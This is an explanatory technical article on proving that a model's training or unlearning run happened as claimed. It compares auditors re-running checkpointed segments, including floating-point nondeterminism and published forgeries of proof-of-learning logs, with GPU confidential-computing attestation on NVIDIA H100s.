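# Attesting training and unlearning runs with GPU confidential computing instead of re-running them

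## The claim to be proved and the two ways of proving it

A developer stores a large language model as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a program reads text in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error. Machine unlearning changes those weights further and is meant to remove the influence of chosen data, called the forget set, while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

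Someone who receives only the finished model file cannot tell which program ran or which data it used, but regulators and customers have reasons to ask. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on training shared between several organisations, gives the example of a provider who must show a regulator that a model never trained on personal or copyrighted data.

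An auditor can answer such questions by running the work again and comparing the results, or the hardware can sign a record of the work as it runs. Signing depends on confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep a machine's operator out of a running computation and let the chip sign a statement of what software it loaded. CPUs had these features first, and NVIDIA brought them to the GPUs that train large models in 2023, with the H100.

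### The claim

Suppose a developer has a model with 70 billion weights, and its training text turns out to contain several thousand medical records that a hospital had no right to release. A regulator orders the developer to remove the records' influence from the model. Retraining from scratch without the records would cost too much, so the developer writes an unlearning program that raises the model's error on the records while keeping it low on a sample of ordinary text, the retain set. The program runs on one server with eight GPUs. The developer then tells the regulator that the records are gone, and the regulator asks for proof.

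"The records are gone" is too vague to check. A version that an auditor can check has five parts:

> The weights with hash h(W) came from program P, run on data D from starting weights W₀ with random seed s.

In symbols, the claim is W = P(D, W₀, s), where W is the new weights, W₀ is the model before unlearning, and D is the forget set together with the retain set. P covers the code, its libraries and its settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The seed s initializes the random number generator and so fixes the order in which the program draws its examples. The hash h(W), a short fingerprint of W, identifies the file the claim is about.

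*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a similar claim for training in general, and its analysis shows why every part is needed. If the developer may choose W₀ freely, they can easily fake a history by declaring that the run started from the final weights and barely changed them. The order of the data matters too. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which the order alone could stop a model from learning, or teach it behaviour that no example in the data contained.

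Two runs of the same program on the same data can end in slightly different weights when the hardware rounds its sums differently, so Choi and colleagues include a noise term in their definition. An auditor who repeats a run therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate. A record made during the run requires no such tolerance, because it contains the hash of the weights that run produced.

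### The parties and their motives

The developer makes the claim and has the most to gain from a false one. Unlearning takes computing time and can damage the model, so the easiest fraud is to run the program on half of the forget set, or to add a little noise to the old weights and present them as new. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) lists the general forms of such fraud as using a different dataset, model architecture or training configuration from the one claimed. Choi and colleagues expect such a developer to cheat only when the chance of discovery looks small, so an imperfect check can still deter fraud. The developer also has honest reasons for secrecy, because code and weights are trade secrets and passing the medical records to another party would repeat the original wrong.

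The auditor who checks the claim is the regulator or someone acting for it. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the data and the weights and will keep them safe. That is a large assumption, because an auditor can lose what it receives, and rival countries may not find a body they would all trust with a detailed view of their AI programmes, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in Part II of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees. An auditor can also give a dishonest verdict, but this is less of a danger if any third party can recheck the evidence.

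When a chip signs the record of a run, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which puts a secret key into each chip and vouches for that key. Re-running requires no special trust in the manufacturer because the auditor can choose which machines to use. Manufacturers keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders have trouble ruling out a flaw or a deliberate back door. Anyone who controlled the manufacturer's signing keys could also vouch for a chip that does not exist.

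Much of the literature adds an operator, usually a cloud company that owns the machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, starts with clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and cannot see whether it did the work. In the medical-records case, the developer owns the server, so the party with a motive to cheat can open it and physically access the memory. This setting is harder than the one confidential computing mainly serves, where a customer wants protection from a cloud company's software and staff.

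### From a hash to an attestation report

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to construct two different files that produce the same string. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, while its hash under the common SHA-256 function takes up 32 bytes. If the developer alters one weight, the hash changes completely. The regulator can keep the hash and use it later to recognise the file, but cannot reconstruct the weights from it.

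This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a way to fix a choice now and reveal it later. Before the run, the developer sends the regulator the hashes of the program and of the forget set. If the developer produces the files in a later dispute, the regulator hashes them to check whether they are the ones promised. For this reason, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, has developers hand over only hashes of their training records at first. The scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) likewise collects hashes of the training data when the developer submits a proof and later checks the data against them. A seed may have so few possible values that anyone could find it by hashing each one, so the developer appends a long random string to it before hashing.

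A commitment shows that a file has stayed the same, but not who issued the hash. A digital signature can show who issued it. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. If the developer signs the hash of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights partway through the run), the regulator knows that the hash came from the developer and that nobody changed it on the way. The developer can still sign a false statement, so a signature is stronger evidence if the key is inside a chip, where the developer can't reach it.

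The regulator then has to know that a given public key really belongs to a chip, because the developer could otherwise generate a key on a laptop and present it as a GPU's key. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the key in each GPU. The regulator needs to obtain only the root key through a trustworthy channel, and can then follow this chain of certificates for each of the eight GPUs.

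A developer could also reuse old evidence, for example by running honest software in March, keeping the signed report, and submitting it in June with weights from a different run. To prevent this, the regulator picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and requires the chip to include it in the report, which shows that the report was signed after the nonce was chosen. A regulator who first hears of the run after it has finished is too late to send a nonce. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating the job of requesting evidence from the job of checking it. An initiator sends the request and the nonce when the work starts, and later passes the evidence to whoever needs to check it.

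The chip protects a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated place to run code that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Intel's older SGX technology isolates part of a single application. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so ordinary training software runs inside without a rewrite. In the medical-records case, the unlearning program runs in such a machine, and the eight GPUs join it in confidential-computing mode. An administrator on the host can still cut the power but, if the isolation holds, cannot lower the learning rate halfway through or swap the forget set in memory for something harmless.

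Remote attestation combines these pieces. In Intel TDX, the processor's trusted module hashes the virtual machine's contents when the host creates it. This hash is called a measurement. Software inside the machine can later request a report that contains the measurements and a short field that the software fills in. An isolated Intel component checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificate chain leads back to Intel. To tie its results to the report, the unlearning program fills the field with a single hash covering the starting weights, the data, the final weights and the nonce. The regulator checks the signature and the certificate chain, compares the measurement with the one expected for the published program, and then reads the field.

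The evidence for the data and weights is thus one step weaker than the evidence for the code, because the hardware measures the code, which then measures everything else. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that a verifier can believe the hash a server reports for its secret weights because the verifier has checked the source code that computed it. Someone therefore has to read the unlearning program, because if it contains an option that skips a file, or hashes one copy and trains on another, the signature will be valid but the record will be false.

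### Replay and attestation

Replay means re-executing all or part of a documented run and comparing the resulting weights with those on record. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) gave the method its usual form. The developer saves checkpoints along with the batches and settings used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps to the next, and accepts if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The auditor has to trust only arithmetic and its own computers, not a chip maker's signature, but it needs the data, the weights and the computing time to repeat the steps. Choi and colleagues point out that a government which replayed every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined, so practical schemes replay a sample. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, uses sealed measurements from the run to decide which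 intervals to repeat. As Thudi and colleagues explain, a match within tolerance shows only that the declared step is plausible, because other data might have produced matching weights.

With attestation, the auditor trusts the hardware instead of repeating the run. The auditor checks signatures, compares hashes and reads the program, and does not need to see the medical records. The developer has to plan for this, because the record must be made during the run. If the unlearning program ran last week on an ordinary server, that run cannot be attested now, and the developer must either run the program again in a TEE or submit to replay. Attestation adds little computing compared with a second run. Chantasantitam and colleagues built their system on Intel TDX and an H100 and measured less than 11 percent overhead for common operations, relative to confidential computing without their additions.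 An attested record covers only the run it describes. Petrie and Aarne note that a TEE does not prevent a developer from using other software elsewhere. The regulator can therefore learn from the record that an unlearning run took place and what it produced, but has to find out separately whether the developer's customers are using those weights.

Ordinary attestation also cannot detect some interference during a run. It measures the virtual machine as it started, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in a library such as PyTorch can change the outcome without changing the measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to catch such interference, but it was tested on small classifiers answering queries, a far smaller workload than eight GPUs updating 70 billion weights.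 Purely mathematical proofs would require neither a second run nor trusted hardware, but they are too slow to have displaced replay and attestation. The same paper cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Jin and colleagues combine replay and attestation by recording a run outside a TEE and later re-executing sampled blocks of it inside one.

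### Three statements that a valid record can seem to prove

If every signature checks out, or every replayed step matches, the regulator has good evidence that the declared program ran on files with the declared hashes and produced the new weights. To conclude that the developer has complied with the order, the regulator would also need to establish two further statements.

A hash identifies the declared data but does not show whether they are the right data or whether they are complete. If the hospital's list omits three hundred records, or if other web pages in the training text quote the records at length, the program can run correctly on a forget set that is too small. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside bodies for facts such as where a dataset came from. A program in a TEE can check that the forget set contains every entry on the hospital's list, and this result can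 be attested like the output of any other declared program. The hospital remains responsible for whether the list itself is correct.

The other claim is that the resulting model lacks the knowledge. Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can establish this from the weights alone, because training on two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights. A developer could leave the model unchanged and produce a training history in which other batches replace the medical records. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only that a particular unlearning algorithm ran. Whether that algorithm removes any knowledge has to be tested separately, because an approximate method like the one in the example can run exactly as declared and still fail. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests for this, including attempts to infer from a model's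 answers whether it was trained on a given record, and measurements of how fast it relearns what it supposedly forgot. It finds that behavioural tests offer no formal guarantee, and cites a model that passed one criterion for unlearning and failed another.

For the medical records, then, the regulator should ask for an attested or replayable run, the hospital's confirmation of the forget set, and tests of the model itself. It should also hash the weights the testers used and check that the result equals h(W), because otherwise the tests were run on a different model.

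## Re-running the training: procedure, cost and failures

An auditor can replay a run only if the developer saved enough information during it. Suppose the unlearning program in the medical-records case takes 1,000 steps, each on one batch of text, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into twenty segments, and the auditor can replay any one of them without replaying the others.

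### The log and the check

Jia and colleagues proposed the procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to catch hired machines that returned bad results. It works for unlearning with little change. At every step, the developer's program records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A checkpoint often has to hold more than the weights, because many programs use an optimizer such as Adam, which carries running averages from one step to the next. A replay can't start midway without those averages. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), Adam's averages are twice the size of the weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model, twenty checkpoints take up 2.8 terabytes for the weights alone, and about 8.4 terabytes with the averages.

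The developer encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and submits it with a timestamp. The medical records can stay with the developer for now, since the log already commits the developer to their hashes. The auditor then works through five steps:

1. Check the signature and the timestamp, and decrypt the log.
2. Establish where the starting weights came from.
3. Choose some segments, request the data for them, and compare the data with the hashes in the log.
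4. Load the checkpoint at the start of a segment and run the 50 steps with the recorded batches, settings and seed.
5. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the next checkpoint, and accept the segment if the distance is within a tolerance.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the last test as a formula. A log of weights θᵢ and batches xᵢ is valid if, for every i,

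> d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here g is the training procedure that leads from one checkpoint to the next, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance.

The second step stops a developer from starting the log at a nearly finished model. If the run began from random weights, Jia and colleagues apply a statistical test of whether the weights look random, and in their experiments weights failed it after a few steps of training. If the run began from an existing model, that model needs its own log. In the medical-records case, the regulator may not need to replay the original training. It mainly wants to know that W₀ is the model customers were using, and a hash of the released file, taken before the order, would show that.

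### Why honest reruns differ

With exact arithmetic, the tolerance could be zero. But computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, the total is 100, because each sum of 100.4 rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

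Real hardware keeps more digits, but the total still depends on the order in which numbers are added. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic they add up to 23.3828144 in that order, and to 23.3828125 if 0.2 comes second. Developers often store numbers in 16 bits to save memory, and rounding these totals to 16 bits gives 23.390625 and 23.375, which widens the gap from about two millionths to more than a hundredth.

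A GPU gets its speed by splitting sums like these among thousands of threads, and the split depends on the chip. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPU types have different numbers of processing units, so their kernels (small programs that each carry out a single operation) divide a matrix multiplication differently. Differences in cache size and memory delay also affect the order in which threads do their work. Different GPUs can also generate different random numbers from the same seed. Across the five GPU types they compared, one of PyTorch's random number functions produced the same values for requests of up to 40,960 numbers, but an older GPU started to deviate at 40,961.

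Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on a single GPU type, using the same software and seed and PyTorch's deterministic settings. Jia and colleagues had less success when they trained two small image classifiers for 78,000 steps and repeated the runs from the same starting weights with the same batches. For the smaller classifier, the rerun ended about 96 percent as far from the original as a model trained independently. PyTorch's deterministic settings cut this error to 57 percent, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not reduce the error on the larger classifier at all. When Jia and colleagues repeated the smaller classifier's run one step at a time, restarting from the saved weights each time, the error was about 0.1 percent. An auditor therefore wants short segments, which require the developer to store more checkpoints.

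### What a tolerance lets through

The auditor has to set the tolerance above the error of an honest rerun, or it will accuse honest developers. But any false segment whose error is below the tolerance will also pass. Jia and colleagues used one fixed tolerance for a whole run and argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model.

Zhang and colleagues disputed this later in 2021 by forging logs with less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues re-examined their methods in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Neither team got one of the methods to work, and the other worked only with a loose tolerance and checkpoints far apart. An auditor can block the second method by requiring short segments between checkpoints.

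Fang and colleagues then found a weakness that short segments do not fix. If a log reports only tiny changes between checkpoints, the reported and recomputed changes are both smaller than the tolerance, so their difference is too small for the auditor to flag. Such forged logs required almost no computing and passed even when the auditor recomputed every segment. The tests used small image classifiers, but the argument does not depend on the size of the model.

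Unlearning may be especially easy to fake. An unlearning run is often short and moves the weights only a little, so the changes in a genuine run may be close to the tolerance. A developer who adds some noise to W₀ and calls the result unlearned also needs only a log of tiny changes to connect the two models.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the way the auditor chose segments. To reduce computation, Jia and colleagues proposed that the auditor recompute only the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they expected forged logs to contain sudden jumps. Fang and colleagues built logs in which the largest changes were genuine and the rest were false. An auditor who checked the five largest changes per pass found nothing wrong. This attack requires the developer to know in advance which segments the auditor will check.

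A tolerance that shrinks along with the reported change stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody can prove proof-of-learning secure without a better theory of how noise affects training. They also tried to construct a genuine training history that ended at somebody else's model, by reordering the data or inventing new data, and failed. This offers some reassurance to owners of stolen models, because a thief lacks the original starting weights and training records, but a developer who forges an unlearning log has them.

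### Making reruns exact

If honest reruns matched bit for bit, the auditor could compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. Two research groups have achieved such matches for fairly small models.

Srivastava and colleagues have the developer compute in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Two GPUs' results usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding removes the difference. This fails when the results are on either side of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 are when rounding to whole numbers. The developer's program therefore records whether it rounded each value up or down, and the auditor's program rounds the same way. The record leaves out values that were already so close to a rounded one that copying the direction could give the auditor a different result.

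With this method, runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU ended in identical weights. One test trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and the other fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at each step. But each step covered only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the record grows with the amount of text. At the same rate, a batch of a million tokens would add at least 35 gigabytes per step, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Nearly all of the record is unnecessary, since the auditor's program had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

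The rounding record also gives a little freedom to a dishonest developer who knows the auditor's GPU type. The developer can work out where the auditor will follow the record and choose the direction of rounding there. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to do much harm, because so few roundings matter that the developer has a limited set of models to choose from, and because changing the GPU type in their tests moved the weights about 120 times less than changing the order of the data. They leave a full analysis to later work.

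Arun and colleagues instead fix the order of the additions, using a library called RepOps. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order, or all at once, but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence. The developer then doesn't need to store a rounding record, but the GPU runs more slowly because it can't split the sums as freely.

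| Work | Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50, training | A40, Titan XP or RTX 2080 Ti | 17% for the developer, 29% for the auditor |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuning | A40, Titan XP or RTX 2080 Ti | 38% for the developer, 69% for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | A100, 40 GB | 312% for each party |
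| Arun and colleagues | Llama (1 billion), training | A100, 40 GB | 67% for each party |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama (1 billion), training | T4, 16 GB | 374% for each party |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama (8 billion), fine-tuning of small added matrices | A100, 80 GB | 126% for each party |

The two sets of figures have different baselines. Srivastava and colleagues compare their method with the same training without rounding or writing to disk, while Arun and colleagues compare theirs with ordinary 32-bit PyTorch. A developer who normally trains in 16 bits would need further time and memory to move to 32. Both methods still take far less computation than cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues estimate require at least 10,000 times as much as running the program itself.

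Neither system, as published, could replay the medical-records run exactly. RepOps works in 32 bits and guarantees matching results only if each party uses a single GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model would take up 280 gigabytes in 32 bits, three and a half times the memory of the largest GPU in the table. An exact replay on eight GPUs would also require them to combine their partial sums in a fixed order, and both groups leave runs on several GPUs to future work. The auditor would have to obtain the same type of server and software and hope for an exact match, or accept results that match within a tolerance.

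Where training can be rerun exactly, disputes can be settled with little recomputation. In the scheme by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same job to two or more companies. If the results differ, a referee compares the hashes of the companies' checkpoints and finds the first checkpoint where they differ. The companies rerun the segment leading up to it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they find the step where their runs diverged. They then compare hashes of each operation within that step, and the referee recomputes at most one operation. With twenty checkpoints per round, each company reruns less than 6 percent of the training.

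A regulator with no GPU cluster could act as referee between the developer and an independent auditor who had repeated the run. The guarantee holds only if at least one of those two is honest, so it fails if the auditor colludes with the developer.

### Checking some of the segments

The amount of computation a full replay needs depends on how the developer did the unlearning. If the developer retrained the model from scratch without the deleted records, the auditor has to repeat that full training run. Xue and colleagues describe a design called SISA that needs less computation, because it trains separate sub-models on separate parts of the data. A deletion then requires retraining only the sub-model that had seen the deleted records, and an auditor could replay only that retraining.

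The auditor can save more by checking a random sample of segments. Suppose it picks each segment with probability p, independently of the others. One false segment escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false segments all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The auditor therefore picks at least one false segment with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.12, the auditor expects to repeat 12 percent of the run and has a 12 percent chance of catching a single false segment. If the developer stopped the program halfway and invented the rest, ten of the twenty segments are false and the chance of discovery is 72 percent. If all twenty are false, it is about 92 percent. Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who skipped most of the work but poor at catching one who falsified a single segment. To catch a single false segment with 95 percent probability, the auditor would have to set p at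 0.95 and repeat almost the whole run.

The formula assumes that the developer submits the complete log before the auditor chooses segments, that the developer can't predict the choice, and that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If recomputation exposes a false segment only with probability q, the chance of discovery falls to 1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ. For the forged logs of tiny changes, q was zero, so sampling more segments would not have helped. An auditor with evidence about where to look, such as the sealed measurements in *ReplayAudit*, may do better than by sampling uniformly.

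An auditor who repeats only a sample of the training can still receive most of the data. Jia and colleagues calculate that if a run makes E passes through the data, with the examples shuffled each time, and the auditor repeats a share f of each pass, the auditor will receive a share 1 − (1 − f)ᴱ of the dataset. An auditor who repeats 12 percent of each of twenty passes through the forget set will receive about 92 percent of the medical records.

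### What the auditor needs and must keep secret

To repeat a segment, the auditor needs its data batches, the checkpoints at its start and end with the optimizer's averages, and the program with its exact library versions, settings and seed. The auditor also needs GPUs with enough memory for the model, preferably of the same type as the developer's. In the medical-records case, it needs a server with eight matching GPUs. If the dispute starts several years after the run, the auditor may struggle to find the old hardware and run the old software on it.

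The developer has to trust the auditor with all of this. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that, for a model with secret weights, their scheme works only if the developer is willing to show the weights to the auditor. Fang and colleagues think the developer doesn't need to publish the data and can send it to the auditor through a secure channel during the check, but the auditor still ends up with a copy. Recomputing the segments inside a TEE, as Jin and colleagues do, can reduce this exposure.

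A patient whose record is in the forget set could not re-run the training in the auditor's place, even with a large enough computer, because the patient would also need everyone else's records. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, agree with Thudi and colleagues that even then, matching weights could not prove the deletion.

Replay also conflicts with the order to delete. The developer has to keep the medical records until the audit is over, along with W₀ and the early checkpoints, which may still contain what the model learned from the records. During the audit, a second organisation holds copies of all this material. The regulator would have to set a date by which both organisations must delete it, and would then need a way to check that they had.

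## Starting a GPU in confidential-computing mode and checking its report

A regulator who accepts attestation in place of replay needs evidence that the developer's GPUs were in confidential-computing mode during the run. A GPU collects this evidence as it starts up. Outside researchers have studied this process in detail on NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100.

An H100 can't provide this protection alone, because its driver (the software that programs use to access the GPU) has to run inside a confidential virtual machine. The PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU is outside the protected area, and the design assumes that an attacker can read and alter anything sent over it.

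### From power-on to shared keys

The host chooses the GPU's mode, and the choice takes effect at the next reset. NVIDIA describes three modes for the H100. "Off" is ordinary operation. "On" activates every protection and disables the performance counters, which could leak information about the computation. "DevTools" imitates the protected mode but keeps the counters available so programmers can find out why their code is slow. In the medical-records case, the developer controls the host and can pick any of the three modes, so the regulator should accept only a report that shows "on".

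After the reset, several small processors inside the GPU start in turn, and each verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the next. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, give the order, which they take from a post on NVIDIA's developer forum and fill in from the driver's source code:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only code that checks the FSP's firmware. On boards with an external security chip, that chip checks the firmware too.
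2. The driver sends the FSP the location of the first code for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The FSP checks the code's hash and signature before starting it.
3. That code fetches, checks and loads the GSP's main firmware, which the driver also supplies.
4. The GSP checks and starts SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies data from the virtual machine.

These checks keep out firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign, but an old version with a known flaw can pass because its signature is still valid. The auditor has to catch that later by looking at which versions the GPU loaded.

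The GPU also has to shut out the host. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers, which store settings and status, and can read the GPU's memory. According to NVIDIA, the firmware in confidential-computing mode wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall before opening the PCIe link. The firewall hides most control registers and blocks direct access to the compute protected region, which can take up about 90 percent of the GPU's memory.

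During the unlearning run, the weights, the current batch and the running code are all unencrypted in this region, protected only by the firewall. Gu and colleagues explain that the design does not defend against someone opening the chip package and probing the memory inside, because that attack is considered too impractical.

The driver and the GSP then need keys to encrypt what they send each other over the PCIe link. They agree on a secret through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for identifying devices and setting up encrypted connections. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same secret, but someone recording the link can't work it out.

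The two sides derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and the remaining 32 belong to eight copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's evaluation of H100s on Google Cloud, also reports 44 keys.

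The GPU still won't run programs until software in the virtual machine switches it to a "ready" state. The software should do this only after the GPU's report has passed every check. Because the software makes the switch, a running GPU doesn't prove that anyone checked the report.

### How work and data cross the PCIe link

The CPU keeps the GPU out of the virtual machine's private memory, and the firewall keeps the CPU out of the GPU's protected region. The two therefore exchange data through staging buffers, which are areas of ordinary memory that the host can also read.

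Suppose the unlearning program has to send its next batch of medical records to the GPU. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the batch in private memory and copies the encrypted version to a staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way, except that the copy engine encrypts them and the virtual machine decrypts them.

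The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches to each message a tag that only someone with the key can compute. If the host changes one bit of the encrypted batch, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message. The host might instead record the message for batch 7 and send it again in place of batch 8, so that the program trains on batch 7 twice and never on batch 8. To prevent this, the sender and receiver both count the messages and use the count when encrypting and checking each one, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The repeated message was encrypted with an earlier count, so its tag doesn't match.

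Large transfers are split into many pieces. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a transfer of 8.25 gibibytes from a newer GPU, the B200, and counted 17,505 decryptions of about 517 kilobytes each. At that size, copying the example model's 140 gigabytes of weights off the GPUs would require about 270,000 decryptions.

Commands also need protection, because a host that could alter them could change the computation without touching the data. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver sends the commands that manage the GPU's memory. The driver first sends SEC2 a fixed set of commands, which it signs but doesn't encrypt. These set up sixteen more channels whose queues are inside the protected region, and later commands travel through those channels encrypted. The host can tamper with the pointers to the first set, but SEC2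 rejects any command without a valid signature, so the attack would stall the run without falsifying it.

The driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GSP but leaves their headers readable, and a table in the same memory lists where each message is. Gu and colleagues found that the table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can easily locate it by searching memory for a page that begins with that page's address. The attacker can then read in the headers how many parts each message has, which is often enough to guess what kind of command it contains. An auditor who only wants to know whether the run was genuine can tolerate this, since reading a header doesn't change the weights, but the hospital may care more about what an observer could learn.

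### What outside researchers could confirm

NVIDIA publishes few specifications for this system, and the only part with public source code is the driver's kernel module, which runs inside the virtual machine's operating system. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University modified that module to record what passed through it. They ran it on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, giving each virtual machine one GPU. They also replaced the encryption library that NVIDIA's programming software uses, so they could see which keys it used, and wrote a program that deliberately caused memory faults to follow how the GPU reported them.

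To test the firewall, they acted as a hostile host and tried to read every control register on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential-computing mode. The register space on an H100 is 16 megabytes, so reading it four bytes at a time took about 4.2 million reads per GPU.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential-computing mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
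| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall works, but 1,042 fields still returned a value, and the researchers couldn't find out what most of them mean. In the one use they identified, the GPU uses registers meant for counting memory accesses to tell the driver where it has put its latest fault message. The host can read these registers too, which the researchers consider a low risk because faults are rare. They ask NVIDIA to explain the other fields and why the host needs them. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the fields are harmless, because exposing one sensitive register could matter more than exposing a thousand temperature readings. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones a host could change.

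The researchers found another possible weakness in memory wiping. SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, so its signal that a wipe has finished crosses the link unprotected, and the host could alter it. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

For several parts of the system they could only offer informed guesses:

- They don't know how the GSP checks SEC2's firmware or how NVIDIA updates it. They assume that it works like the earlier steps, with a signature and a key built into the hardware.
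- NVIDIA's patents have SEC2 switching on the protected mode and signing the report, while an NVIDIA presentation assigns both tasks to the FSP. Both processors are inside the trusted area, so Gu and colleagues think the difference has no effect on security.
- The part of the driver that starts users' programs on the GPU is closed. The researchers saw it fetch the expected keys, but could only infer that it encrypts the program's code, its arguments and its command queue.

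The last guess matters most for an unlearning record, because every step of the unlearning program passes through that closed software. NVIDIA states that the commands and programs cross the link encrypted and signed, but an auditor has to partly trust the company on this.

### Checking the report

The GPU's attestation report is a signed list of what it loaded and how the host configured it. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's verifier, the program that checks the report, goes about it. With the nonce included, the procedure has seven steps:

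1. Collect five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates.
2. Replace the root certificate with a trusted local copy, and check the signatures along the chain up to that root.
3. Ask NVIDIA's certificate status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. Request a report with a fresh nonce, and check that the report contains it.
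5. Check the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
6. Read the versions of the driver and the card's built-in firmware (VBIOS) from the report, download NVIDIA's reference manifest for each, and check the manifests' signatures.
7. Compare the report's 64 measurement records with the values that the manifests allow.

The verifier replaces the root certificate that came from the driver, because a tampered driver could supply its own root and a chain of false certificates leading to it.

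The device identity certificate belongs to a key that NVIDIA burned into that particular chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it measures its security fuses, which NVIDIA set in the factory, and derives a separate attestation key from the measurements. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the report.

Each of the 64 records contains a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A reference manifest is NVIDIA's signed list of the hashes that a particular release should produce. A match shows that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA expects, but not that its components are safe. The auditor should also decide which releases to accept. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of firmware, driver and mode, with the status of each manifest. According to the matrix, servers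 with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later don't support downgrading to version 1.7.1 or earlier, which makes it harder for a developer to reintroduce an old flaw.

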